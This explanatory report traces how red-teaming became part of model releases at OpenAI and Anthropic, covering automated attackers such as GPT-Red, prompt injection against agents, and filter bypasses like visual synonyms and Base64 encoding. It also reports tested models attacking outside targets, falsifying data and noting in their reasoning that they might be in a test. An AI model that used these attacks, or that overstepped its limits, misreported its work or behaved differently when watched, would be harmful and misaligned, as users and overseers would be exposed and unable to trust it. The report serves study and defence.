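*R*(example) rewards the first attempt for staying close to a sample attack for that goal, and *R*(variety) applies to later attempts. *R*(length) discourages long attacks, because the red model could otherwise pad its attacks with arbitrary text to make them look different. The terms are multiplied, so a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on another.

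Beutel and colleagues attacked GPT-4 Turbo with red models about the size of GPT-3.5. The red models had no safety training, since it might have made them refuse to write attacks. The first test was to jailbreak GPT-4 Turbo, meaning to get an unsafe reply that its training should prevent. The goals came from an Anthropic dataset of people's attempts to draw out unsafe replies, so the range of the automated attacks still depended partly on what those people had thought of. The researchers used OpenAI's own moderation classifier to judge whether an attack had succeeded.

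| Method | Successful attacks | Variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning as in Perez and colleagues | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| The same, with a penalty for resembling earlier attacks | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Generated goals and rewards | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, multi-step | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Generated goals, multi-step, rewarded for style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

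The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its attacks were roughly ten times as varied in style. The paper's own checks make this improvement less impressive than the table suggests. When Beutel and colleagues counted only attacks that achieved the assigned goal, the success rate fell to 15% for the single-step version and 3% for the multi-step versions. The red model had mostly learned to get any unsafe reply that the moderation classifier would flag, regardless of its assigned goal. The generated goals therefore contributed less than the design implies. In a separate experiment, the sample attacks contributed more to variety than the rule-based rewards did.

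The second test was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page, and the model follows them instead of its user. A general classifier is of little use here, because a link or a change of style may be what one user wanted and an intrusion for another. Generated graders suit this problem well. They were also the only measure of success, so the red model had no other measure to satisfy instead. The success rate rose from 2% with prompting alone to 32% with single-step training, 42% with multi-step training and 35% with the version rewarded for style. That last version produced the most varied style, but the results differed so much between runs that three training runs per method are too few to separate the methods with confidence.

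Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between runs, and that a red model can succeed by finding a weakness in the grader rather than in the target, which is an older problem. They had anecdotal evidence that narrower criteria make this rarer, but described the problem as unsolved. Variety is also difficult to measure. Attacks from the method with the repetition penalty scored better for variety than those from plain reinforcement learning, but looked fairly uniform to people who read them.

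### Attacking models that use tools

Prompt injection became more important as companies gave models tools. An agent, a model that can take actions such as sending email, running code or browsing the web, can directly cause damage that a chatbot could only describe. It also reads a lot of text that neither its user nor its developer wrote.

Attacks on agents are harder to automate. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), an attack succeeds only if the agent carries out a particular action with the right details, often after several steps of reasoning. Jailbreak algorithms can measure whether the target is moving closer to agreeing and gradually improve their attacks. *Learning to Inject* (2026) reports that this works poorly for injections, because a more compliant agent doesn't necessarily send the right message to the right address. Agent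 testing therefore still relied heavily on people and hand-written prompts. The red model trained for *Learning to Inject* succeeded in 21.88% of attempts against a model specially trained to resist injection, while fixed-template attacks never succeeded.

*Agent Against Agent* (2026) divides the newer methods into those that train a red model by reinforcement learning and those that search for a working attack by trying variations. It also reports that major AI companies increasingly rely on automated attacks to test and strengthen their systems. Google's tests of Gemini are one example.

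OpenAI's GPT-Red is the largest published effort of this kind. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained it by self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time. Perez and colleagues had suggested joint training in 2022. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks a task for the defending model, such as a web search, and a place where a real attacker could insert text, such as one search result.
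2. The attacker receives a goal, for example getting the defender to send private data elsewhere. It tries out attacks on the defender, reads what happens, revises them and submits one.
3. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, for instance by changing something that an outsider could not reach. A rejected attack earns nothing.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place. The attacker gets a reward if the attack works, and the defender gets one for resisting and finishing the job.
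5. Both models train on the result.

In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack, much as DeepMind's red model had settled on invisibility. OpenAI's remedy was to train against many defenders with different strengths, since no single trick beat all of them. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one model often failed on the others. This training rewards varied attacks without the formula for variety that had caused Beutel and colleagues so much trouble. But the attacks can only be as varied as the defenders require. *AutoPI* (2026) notes that most automated attackers are still rewarded for each success, and uses a classification of attack types to steer its own attacker toward substantially different attacks.

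OpenAI trained GPT-Red from GPT-5.5, using about as much computing as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a production model, and keeps it internal. It then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a step DeepMind had not taken. Earlier versions of GPT-Red had contributed to other models since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to the company's announcement.

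That announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), gives the most quoted comparison with people. The researchers recreated a 2025 public competition in which people had tried to inject instructions into agents. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of the scenarios, while the human testers found one in 13%. The tasks and goals differed from those in its training, so memorization alone doesn't explain the result. GPT-Red also attacked a real vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it got the agent to cut a price to the minimum, order an expensive item and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

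A good part of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from fast trial and error. Wallace and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack, and much better when it could test its attacks on the target first. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) adds that open competitions attract many beginners, who lower the average, and that automated methods often make orders of magnitude more attempts than a person. The extra attempts are no drawback for a developer looking for faults, since they are the reason to automate, but the gap is weak evidence of how machines compare with the best human testers.

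The results for GPT-5.6 vary with the test. According to OpenAI, it fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, in which the attacker writes to the model as a user. On attacks and tasks that Wallace and colleagues kept out of its training, it resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the set. According to the paper, its repeat of the competition overstates the danger in practice because it left out the other safeguards around the model. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the human attacks from the 2025 competition, but those were written for other models. *AutoPI* argues that a fixed set of attacks is a less informative measure of robustness as models improve.

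### What people still find

In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red isn't better than human red-teamers in every respect, and that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses. This is because GPT-Red searched thoroughly, but only within the tasks, attack locations, goals and tests of success that OpenAI's researchers chose. The search didn't cover an attacker who can tamper with two of the agent's tool results, such as a web page and an email, or who has a goal that isn't on the researchers' list. GPT-Red also had less training on images, on attacks that develop over several turns, and on jailbreaks. DeepMind had already found that longer conversations expose failures that a single question doesn't.

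Evidence that people do better at particular tasks is limited. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) compared automated and manual attempts at the same challenges. Automated attempts had a higher success rate on most of them, especially those that rewarded systematic search or pattern matching. People sometimes did better where a challenge called for creative reasoning or a new approach. But these challenges have known solutions, so they can't show whether people or automated systems are better at noticing a problem that nobody has defined.

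Practitioners have been slower to adopt automation than the research would suggest. Of the 15 red-teamers in China whom Ren and colleagues interviewed, 11 had high hopes for it but did not rely on existing tools. One objected that recognizing harmful content often takes human thinking, because a machine has no emotional understanding of it. The interviews predate GPT-Red, but the objection concerns the grader more than the attacker, and a better attacker doesn't make judgments about harm more reliable.

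*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) makes the related argument that automation should leave testers room to build skill and to make the important choices themselves. Red-teaming has no standard measure of success, so people have to decide what a result means, and they need experience of attacking models to decide well. If programs do all the routine attacks, new testers have fewer chances to learn.

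OpenAI has so far kept both human and automated red-teaming. Its system card for GPT-5.6 reports that an automated search for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on one Nvidia A100 chip. Universal jailbreaks are single attacks that work on many different requests. OpenAI also had its own experts and outside testers attack the safeguards, and planned to run the automated search continuously after release.

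## How did red-teaming become a release step at OpenAI?

OpenAI was checking unreleased models for dangers years before it asked outsiders to attack them. In a footnote to the company's 2024 white paper, Ahmad and colleagues mention "preliminary risk assessments" for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and Codex, its 2021 model for writing computer code. They say these assessments laid the groundwork for external red-teaming, but they don't describe them. In a recruitment notice for testers, OpenAI (2023) says that its early efforts were mostly internal and that it later began working with a group of outside experts.

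### Outside testers for DALL-E 2

OpenAI began using outside testers with the image generator DALL-E 2. In February 2022 it invited 23 researchers to look for flaws in the model, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI systems. In April it opened a preview to a limited number of users.

The best-known finding was about getting past filters with "visual synonyms", harmless words that produce a forbidden-looking image. The newsletter year2049, in *DALL·E 2*, illustrated the term with blood and ketchup. A filter that checks the words of a prompt will stop a request for a man with blood all over his shirt but may let through the same request with ketchup, although the picture looks much the same. According to Ahmad and colleagues, red-teamers used visual synonyms to get past the defenses against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI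 strengthened those defenses before release.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the 23 researchers. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (May 2022) reported better text filters and credited lessons from early users, who had already made over 3 million images. OpenAI later made pictures of people more diverse when a prompt such as "firefighter" specified no race or gender, and *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* links that change to the preview too. The researchers probably found the problems, and the users probably showed how often they mattered.

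The repair also didn't carry over to the next product. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* of October 2023, early versions of DALL-E 3 were again vulnerable to visual synonyms, so testers had to find the same gap a second time.

OpenAI also used the findings to warn users. Miles Brundage, then its head of policy research, told the reporter that nobody had a foolproof answer to bias and that much of the work at that point was being open about the remaining limitations. OpenAI published a document on DALL-E 2's risks and limitations. Pamela Mishkin and Lama Ahmad helped write both that document and the later white paper.

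### Forty-one experts for GPT-4

OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before it released the model. The account in the Frontier Model Forum's *What is Red Teaming?*, a set of case studies from an industry group to which OpenAI belongs, puts their number at 41. They were mostly specialists in:

- fairness, disinformation, AI alignment (making a model's behavior match what people intend), and trust and safety, the work of policing abuse on online services
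- chemistry, biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity
- law, healthcare, education, economics and human-computer interaction

OpenAI chose these fields partly because earlier models had caused trouble in them and partly because users were becoming more interested in them. It chose the testers for their research or experience in those fields. With 41 testers across 13 fields, it had about three per field, so its findings on a subject such as nuclear risk may have depended on a handful of people.

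The experts tested early versions of GPT-4 and then versions with safeguards still in development. OpenAI first guessed where the risks were highest, tested those areas, adjusted its approach, and ran more rounds as it added safeguards.

The published findings are less specific than the list of experts. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the exercise identified initial risks that led to safety research and more testing. OpenAI then reduced many of these risks through technical measures and enforcement of its rules, though some remained. Ahmad and colleagues give one concrete example, in which testers discovered that GPT-4 could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns ordinary text into a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A filter looking for forbidden words won't recognize them in that form. OpenAI followed up with a repeatable experiment that measured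 whether GPT-4 could encrypt or compress a passage so that another model could recover it.

Microsoft, which planned to use GPT-4 in its own products, ran separate tests. From October 2022, more than 20 of its specialists attacked the model without any Microsoft safeguards. More than 50 later tested Bing Chat, its first product to use GPT-4, in weekly rounds during its development. They already had a list of risks from the earlier work, but they found new ones in the finished application that a red team testing only the underlying model would miss.

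### A standing pool of testers

Until 2023, OpenAI chose outside testers separately for each major release. That September it announced the Red Teaming Network, a pool of experts it could call on at any stage of development. The notice lists 26 fields, from chemistry and child safety to anthropology and steganography (hiding messages inside other material). Applicants didn't need experience with AI. Members could commit as little as five hours a year, and OpenAI paid them for the projects they joined.

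The network made external testing easier to repeat, but OpenAI stayed in control of it. OpenAI chose the members, decided whom to call for which model, and required confidentiality agreements that could last indefinitely. OpenAI said it had published many earlier findings, and it described the network as a complement to third-party audits. That description seems right, because an auditor would normally have more say over what to examine and publish.

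### Why OpenAI says it does this

Ahmad and colleagues give four reasons for external red-teaming. It finds new kinds of risk, especially when a model gains a new ability or works in a new medium, such as speech. It tests whether safeguards hold against people trying to get around them. It brings in knowledge the company lacks, such as expertise in regional politics or medicine. It also provides an outside assessment, which makes the results more trustworthy by reducing real or apparent conflicts of interest.

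The visual synonyms and the Base64 finding are good evidence for the claims about new risks and safeguards. The independence argument is weaker, because the testers work for OpenAI under contract. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that testers often have their own research or business interests, and that early access can give them an unfair lead over competitors.

These reasons explain why OpenAI found red-teaming useful by 2024, but they may not be why it started in early 2022. Ahmad, who leads the company's external assessments, traced the method to cybersecurity in a talk that OpenAI's *Red Teaming AI Systems* (2024) summarizes, but added that AI companies also use it to study ordinary use, where nobody means any harm. OpenAI also mentions a commitment it made with other laboratories to invest in red-teaming, but that commitment and President Biden's executive order both came too late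 to explain the start.

### How OpenAI runs a campaign

OpenAI calls an effort to test one model or one subject a campaign. It begins with threat modeling, in which staff work out what could go wrong, who could be harmed, and who or what would cause the harm. For the natural sciences, they might ask whether the model makes a dangerous task faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. OpenAI's own teams set the initial priorities because they know the model best, and outside testers then narrow or widen them.

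OpenAI recruits red-teamers according to the risks it wants to examine. For GPT-4 it prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the possibility that a model might act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading images and bias. Testers did not focus on whether DALL-E 3 might copy itself, because OpenAI judged that an image generator had little effect on that risk.

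OpenAI then decides which version the testers see. Ahmad and colleagues compare four options:

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Early model without safeguards | What the model can do, in time to influence its training | Harder to use, less helpful, and unlike the product; may need extra engineering |
| Model with some safeguards, such as trained refusals | Whether those safeguards hold, and what to add | Still safer or less safe than the final product |
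| Model with safeguards in the system around it as well | Whether filters and refusals work together | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that come with a public product |
| Released product | How everything works together, including enforcement | Users already have it |

Early testing can find a danger while there is still time to change the model, but the finding may be out of date by release. Late testing is more realistic but leaves less time for repairs. OpenAI can test several versions of a model in one campaign, as it did for GPT-4, which costs more but avoids having to choose between early and late testing.

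OpenAI's instructions to testers depend on what it wants to know. It often lets them explore freely when it is looking for unfamiliar risks, but may give them a subject, an imagined attacker and a set reporting format when it wants to check a known one. The interface also affects what testers can do and see. An API, which lets a program send messages to the model, allows a tester to try many prompts quickly, while ChatGPT's ordinary window shows what a customer would experience. A specialized platform can display several replies side by side and ask set questions about them, which produces tidier data but gives testers less freedom to explore.

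Testers write up their findings, usually with the full prompt and reply, the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasons for it. Staff then check each example against company policy. If no policy covers it, they must decide whether to write one or to change how the model should behave.

During red-teaming of GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can hold a spoken conversation, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. A list of forbidden content would probably have missed this behavior. Cloned voices can be used for fraud, and the product was supposed to use only its preset voices. OpenAI built safeguards against the imitation, along with tests that detect when the model's voice drifts from the preset one. Because the testers had a range of voices and accents, OpenAI could also use their recordings to check whether GPT-4o performed equally well, and refused requests equally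 reliably, for different speakers.

Turning findings into automated tests takes another step. With DALL-E 3, for example, ChatGPT passes a user's request to a language model, which writes the prompt for the image model.

1. Red-teamers found ways to obtain misleading images, sexual images and images of self-harm.
2. For some of these subjects, OpenAI used their prompts as seeds, and GPT-4 wrote many more like them.
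3. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, checked whether the language model refused each bad request or rewrote it enough to comply with the rules before DALL-E 3 drew anything.

OpenAI could then run the test on each new version without hiring the people again. This spreads the cost, which Ahmad and colleagues consider high enough to exclude smaller organizations. But the test is now a benchmark and, like other benchmarks, doesn't cover attacks that nobody thought of beforehand.

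Two other limits are harder to fix. A newly found jailbreak is dangerous information, so OpenAI has to restrict who learns of it. And as models improve, testers need to know more to judge whether an answer is dangerous.

### From 41 testers to more than 400

According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), more than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours testing GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. That was about ten times as many people as tested GPT-4, and they averaged roughly twelve hours each. Some tested the model on an internal platform before release, while others attacked the safeguards on the API or in ChatGPT. They focused mainly on violent attack planning, reliable jailbreaks, prompt injection and biological weapons.

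To test how GPT-5 handled violent attacks, OpenAI assembled 25 people from defense, intelligence, law enforcement and security. Each compared replies from GPT-5's reasoning model and its predecessor o3 side by side, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5's reply safer in 65.1% of comparisons (margin of error about 1.4 points). Choosing the safer of two replies is easier than rating a single reply on its own, and Anthropic's reviewers had often disagreed on such ratings. The result shows that GPT-5 was an improvement on o3 but not that it was safe, and the testers did identify potential jailbreaks.

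Testing for prompt injection more clearly changed the product. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors, which let it read sources such as a user's email. They reported 47 findings, and OpenAI considered 10 of them notable. OpenAI updated its safeguards before release but launched the product with some risks unresolved, and it planned further work on them.

Microsoft's red team contributed more than 70 specialists and used an automated tool to generate almost a million hostile conversations. It rated GPT-5's reasoning model at least as safe as o3 in most categories, but found that the model could respond better to some users in mental distress. Because Microsoft sells products that run on OpenAI's models, it has good reason to look for faults but isn't a disinterested judge.

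### Government institutes and specialist firms

Government institutes have also tested OpenAI's systems. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) got early access to ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web. It later red-teamed the released system and found previously unknown vulnerabilities, according to BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI* (2025), a third-party summary of an OpenAI announcement.

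OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes targeted red-teaming in cybersecurity and biology, along with feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also tested the model's safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the institute found a universal jailbreak that drew out prohibited content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided.

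In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the highest cybersecurity risk level under the company's own rules. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes jailbreak testing by staff and outsiders, new rounds of automated attacks, and repeat tests with jailbreaks from earlier campaigns. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Half of the prompts came from an attacker not used in Astra's training, which makes the test harder to pass by memorization.

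Specialist organizations did much of the outside work on Astra:

- Gray Swan, which builds automated attack tools, tested it with 1,810 selected prompt injections. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model.
- Irregular, a security firm, measured its hacking ability. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. In its own account, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the firm notes that neither model solved a challenge at the hardest level.
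- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested its knowledge of biology and whether it refused dangerous requests, including on a version without the biological safeguards.

Irregular's work and part of SecureBio's are capability tests, while Gray Swan's is red-teaming in the strict sense.

Testing for Astra also covered what a model does when no one asks it to cause harm, which the GPT-4 campaign had only begun to consider. UK AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where the internet seemed to be open by accident. When the rules didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into open-source software. When the rules more explicitly forbade it, Astra did so in 2 of 500.

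Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, had three days to test Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test in 50.6% of samples. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rates of misbehavior substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere.

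## How did red-teaming become a release step at Anthropic?

Anthropic's crowdworkers began attacking its models in November 2021, before the company had a product to release. By April 2022, when Bai, Jones and colleagues published *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic was already training models on those attacks. Its chatbot, Claude, reached the public in March 2023. Red-teaming at Anthropic began as a way to produce training data, and no launch depended on what the workers found, whereas OpenAI had first invited outsiders to inspect a product that was about to reach users.

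Anthropic's *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024) describes this early work as purely research, but dates its start to mid-2022, several months later than the company's own papers do. Anthropic knew of a large literature on attacking software but found few standards for attacking language models, so it let the crowdworkers choose their own attacks. It therefore probably didn't take its first method from the security industry.

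### The biology tests of 2023

In the first half of 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts, who tested whether its model would help someone design or acquire a biological weapon. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes the project as a trial of a method that the company hoped to reuse for other national security threats.

The work began with a threat model. Experts and staff decided which information is dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers must be to matter. Accuracy matters because building a weapon takes many correct steps. If a model gets each step right four times in five and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step task correctly only about one time in nine (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Counting alarming replies, as Anthropic had done with its crowdworkers, wouldn't measure this danger.

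The experts then learned to converse with the model and jailbreak it. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that apply to Anthropic's public products, so the project mostly tested the model's capabilities.

In most of the areas tested, the model only occasionally gave detailed, accurate answers at an expert's level, but in some areas it did so more often. Larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help someone misuse biology more than the internet alone would. It thought the effect was probably small, but growing fast enough to become a real danger within two to three years. Changes to training and classifier filters both reduced the risk, and Anthropic added them to its public model, so expert testing had changed a product by July 2023. Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish and gave no figures,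 so outsiders can't judge the size of the danger or of the improvement.

Anthropic published this account five days after it and other companies made commitments at the White House that included testing for biological and cybersecurity risks. The biology tests had started around January, so the commitments can't have prompted them, but they may have encouraged Anthropic to publish the results and expand the work.

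### From an expert's finding to an automated test

Like OpenAI, Anthropic wanted to turn experts' findings into tests that it could run again without the experts. Its 2024 account describes how it builds one:

1. An expert describes a threat in detail and tries to make the model produce it, improvising as she goes.
2. As the experts learn which approaches work, they settle on a standard way of testing.
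3. A language model writes hundreds or thousands of variations on their prompts.
4. Anthropic runs the whole set automatically and gets a number that it can compare between models.

A specialist in elections might find that a model gives the wrong registration deadline to a user who has just moved to another state, then find the same mistake for a few other states. A language model can then write a thousand such questions, varying the state, the wording and the user's circumstances, and the share of wrong answers becomes the test result. Anthropic used this approach for both election integrity and national security. OpenAI did much the same for DALL-E 3, and the method has the same blind spot in Anthropic's tests.

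Anthropic distinguished seven kinds of red-teaming in 2024:

| Kind | Who attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Policy vulnerability testing | Outside experts on subjects in Anthropic's usage policy | Thorn on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on elections |
| Frontier threats | Experts in weapons, cybersecurity and autonomous AI | The biology project |
| Multilingual and multicultural | People who know the language and culture | A project with Singapore's government in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay |
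| Multimodal | Anthropic's Trust & Safety team and outside testers | Images given to Claude 3 |
| Automated | A language model | One model attacks, and Anthropic trains another on the results |
| Crowdsourced | Paid crowdworkers | The attacks of 2021–2022 |
| Community | Members of the public | The 2023 event at DEF CON |

Only some of these were release steps. Anthropic tested Claude 3's handling of images before launch, because a model that can read pictures can also help with fraud or abuse that involves them. But the crowdsourced attacks were research, and the DEF CON participants attacked models that were already public. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that red-teaming before deployment is critical for any release, especially one with new abilities. It also admitted that most of its red-teaming was in English and typically from an American perspective, and that developers' methods differed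 too much to compare the safety of their models objectively.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic tied testing to release in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for increasingly capable models. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), an investigation by the newsletter Obsolete, explains that Anthropic tests a model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping novices make biological weapons or copying itself to other computers. The results determine the model's risk level, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), which determines the safeguards it needs. Anthropic doesn't release the model until those safeguards are ready.

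Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024. According to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*, the new version meant Anthropic would delay releasing any model that came close to certain capabilities, such as giving significant help with a chemical or biological weapon, until the company had measures to contain the risk.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections, after evaluators found that it might help novices build biological weapons. Anthropic had predicted 22 months earlier that such a danger would arise within two to three years. Because of the test results, the company released the model with the stronger protections.

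But Anthropic had also changed the rules. In 2023 it had promised that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would define ASL-4, the next level, including the warning signs it would test for. According to Obsolete, the policy in force when Opus 4 appeared gave general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning signs. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 version "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic published old versions of the policy, and a marked-up copy discussed this change, but the main list of revisions didn't mention it. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, had told the reporter of the Mint article that companies without hard constraints can easily talk themselves into cutting safety work short to stay in the race.

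The 2026 rewrite of the policy weakened the link between test results and release decisions much further. Anthropic's page on the policy describes Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, as a comprehensive rewrite built on two kinds of document, Frontier Safety Roadmaps and Risk Reports. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Whether a bad test result leads to a pause therefore depends on how close the competition is, which red teams can't measure, as well as on whether the safeguards are ready. Anthropic still tests its models, but the results now feed into a written argument about risk, and their effect depends more on whether that argument is sound.

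### The Frontier Red Team

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team grew out of the biology project. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, a former British government official on the technical staff led the frontier-threats work and was launching a new team for it. The team looks for dangerous or otherwise important capabilities and tries to prepare people outside the company for them. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) lists questions the team studies, such as whether models can design biological weapons, run large cyberattacks, improve themselves, build a business or fly drones.

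In one test that Mint describes, Newton Cheng, who ran the team's cybersecurity testing, started a thousand copies of a model and told each to break into a simulated computer or website and steal data. The team ran thousands of tests in October 2024 alone. In another experiment, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month.

Despite its name, the Frontier Red Team mostly tests capabilities. Other groups test the safeguards. The Trust & Safety team ran policy vulnerability testing and the image tests for Claude 3. A Safeguards Research Team develops defenses such as Constitutional Classifiers and looks for new jailbreaks, according to *Introducing Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team*, an unofficial copy of a company announcement. For hacking, the Frontier Red Team would test whether Claude, at its best, can break into a network, and a safeguards tester would test whether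 a stranger can get the public version of Claude to do it. Anthropic needs both results, because a filter's failing one time in a hundred matters much less if the model behind it is a poor hacker.

According to Heaton, the Frontier Red Team is part of both the policy and research organizations. This helps it share results with governments and the public, which Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page gives as part of the team's purpose. The drawback is that warning officials about Claude's abilities also advertises them. Logan Graham, who leads the team, influences releases more directly, since his job includes working out when a model is too dangerous to release.

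That question became urgent in 2026 with the Mythos models, which were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release and instead gave selected organizations access through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. It later extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

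The team supplied much of the case for this. Revell (2026) reports on Graham's public warnings in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* and links the launch of Glasswing to the finding that models could hack devices and steal money. The team also used Claude to prove security properties in more than 100 open-source software libraries, and its experience with Glasswing shaped a scanner that looks for flaws in open-source projects whose maintainers sign up.

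The restricted release is the strongest sign that the team's findings affect what Anthropic sells, but the evidence for it comes from the company and the team's leader. By then Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause, so the restriction looks like a judgment about one model that the company could have made differently.

### Evaluators inside the company

A company uses a new model internally for weeks or months before customers see it, and the model could cause harm during that time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, argued in January 2025 that testing before deployment is therefore not an adequate way to manage the risk.

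According to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR's first work on Claude was an informal pilot under a confidentiality agreement, not an audit. From October 2025 METR reviewed a series of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks red-teaming some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

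In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. A weak argument in a Risk Report is a serious fault because these reports are central to the rewritten policy.

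In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access. He wanted them to check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished models. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun.

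The team has six people. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, sets out the main terms:

- The six have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors.
- They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.
- Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can object to them in public without revealing the hidden material.

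Clubic's French report *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but generally tries to share it when the stakes justify doing so. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, which was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August Risk Report, has a narrow assignment and needs approval to publish. Anthropic also plans an intermediate level, at which evaluators would get more information than SecureBio does and could publish without approval. Its agreement with Accenture, a consulting company, includes red-teaming in the ordinary sense. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this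 kind of work over five years.

### Are six people enough?

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs thinks six evaluators are too few. Anthropic had compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell told Global Security Mag that the comparison counts against Anthropic, because banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Anthropic's six evaluators have an employee's access, but they also receive an employee's volume of documents and must design their own evaluations while reading them. He expects them to find real problems in the areas they reach and to leave others unexamined. He would still rather have the program than not, but he calls it a pilot and says the test is whether the team grows as the models become more capable.

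Neither company has answered him directly on the public record, as far as is known, but some of their statements bear on his point. Anthropic concedes that the bank comparison is imperfect, according to Clubic, and it is adding other evaluators. METR told Reuters that its report would openly describe the scope, access and limitations of its work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Disclosure lets readers see which areas the team didn't examine, but those areas still need to be examined.

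More staff wouldn't answer the objection in Gyges's *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). METR had acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of them. Gyges argues that a financial auditor with such ties would probably have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The October terms, which came a month later, gave METR more freedom to publish than Gyges could have known about, but Anthropic still chooses its evaluators, whereas banks can't choose their examiners.

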